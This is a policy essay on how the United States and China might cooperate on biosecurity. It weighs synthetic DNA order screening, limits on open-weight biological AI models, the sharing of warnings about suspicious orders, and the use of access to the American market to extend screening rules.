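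Screening fits the second kind well. If American suppliers refuse to sell smallpox DNA to a stranger, Americans are safer from anyone who would otherwise have bought it at home, even if China does nothing. The same is true for China, whose leaders do not want another pandemic to start there. ChinaTalk cites a British estimate that every £1 spent on screening averts £3.50 in losses in the United Kingdom alone. The estimate depends on the assumed likelihood of an attack, which nobody knows well, but it illustrates how a country can have reason to screen without counting the benefit to others.

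Other governments have acted without waiting for China. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Union proposed a law that would require screening by every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. A New Zealand bill with a similar requirement has stalled because of a domestic dispute, unrelated to China, over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

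ChinaTalk proposes that the United States and China start with a shared minimum standard for which sequences and customers to check. Each government would then report how many orders its suppliers screen, how much of the market that screening covers and how many orders go to a human reviewer. Even these simple numbers have problems. Dozens of tiny companies can distort the share of suppliers that pass an outside check, although that figure is easy to report. The share of orders is a better measure, but companies are reluctant to disclose their sales.

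Outsiders could check some claims themselves. The MIT test that obtained pieces of the 1918 influenza virus showed that a research team can place orders to find out whether suppliers screen them. Doing this in another country would require that government's permission, or at least its tolerance, but not inspectors inside a military laboratory.

Parallel steps work less well for open models, because users can replace a model more easily than a DNA supplier. One permissive model answers nearly all the dangerous questions in current tests, so a limit in one country mostly delays access to such answers unless the other country has a limit too. Limits on open weights are therefore closer to contingent cooperation, and the China argument is stronger for them.

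Even so, the United States could restrict the few most hazardous biological models for a fixed period without waiting for a treaty. It could say which Chinese releases would make the limit pointless, and review the limit if they appeared. Each side could see whether the other was publishing such models. The main risk is that China would publish an equivalent model during that period, in which case American developers would have lost some months of open release.

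Goldsmith wants the two countries to cooperate directly on open biological models because the danger isn't limited to one country. He proposes that American agencies monitor open-source forums and the dark web for signs that people are building harmful models, and remain willing to exchange intelligence with China. His case for a common interest is persuasive, but sharing intelligence about suspects is among the hardest ways for rivals to cooperate, so it is a poor place to start.

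### Sharing warnings or using the American market

Parallel steps cannot catch an order that a customer splits between a company in Boston and one in Shenzhen. To catch such an order, the companies or their governments would have to compare information.

Mehta and Hopkins argue that growing mistrust between the United States and China can inhibit the sharing of information about suspicious customers and orders. The claim is plausible, but they offer little direct evidence. They don't identify a warning that one side withheld or count how many the two countries exchange. ChinaTalk also expects sharing to be difficult, because no government likes to admit how many potential bioterrorists it has, and China in particular tends to conceal biosecurity failures. It suggests that each country at first deal privately with the customers its own suppliers flag. Neutral organisations such as IBBIS and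 SecureDNA could meanwhile develop common standards and host technical meetings.

Market access can extend American rules to foreign suppliers without trust or an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because suppliers that want American customers have to meet American conditions. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a domestic screening requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. That is more than America's own share of purchases, because suppliers that screen American customers' orders would also screen orders from other customers.

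I find the mechanism credible but the estimate optimistic. The estimate assumes that a rule covers the whole American market and that a supplier will treat all its customers alike. The current policy covers only buyers with federal life-sciences funding. A Chinese company could check orders from American universities and ship all others unchecked, or it could sell only at home and ignore the American rules.

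The 2026 screening policy might add another obstacle, because it requires screeners to report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. China's Data Security Law prohibits organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. A Chinese supplier that wanted American certification might have to break one country's rules to follow the other's, unless the two governments agreed on an exception or the supplier kept its American orders on servers outside China. In that case, market access would reduce the need for diplomacy but not remove it.

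American policy towards Chinese companies could weaken the incentive further. Congress has restricted federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, and early drafts of that law named BGI. A supplier will pay for screening to gain access to the American market only if it expects to get that access. Excluding BGI may be justified on security grounds such as protecting Americans' genetic data, but it would reduce US influence over how the company screens orders from customers elsewhere.

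Many screening gaps outside China may be easier to close. Zakaria and colleagues find that suppliers in low- and middle-income countries often lack screening because their governments have not yet considered it, rather than because anyone opposes it. They recommend that suppliers adopt screening in steps instead of being judged pass or fail, so that a small company could begin with a basic sequence check and add more later. Free software and technical help could bring in these suppliers while the United States and China still disagree about what counts as an incident.
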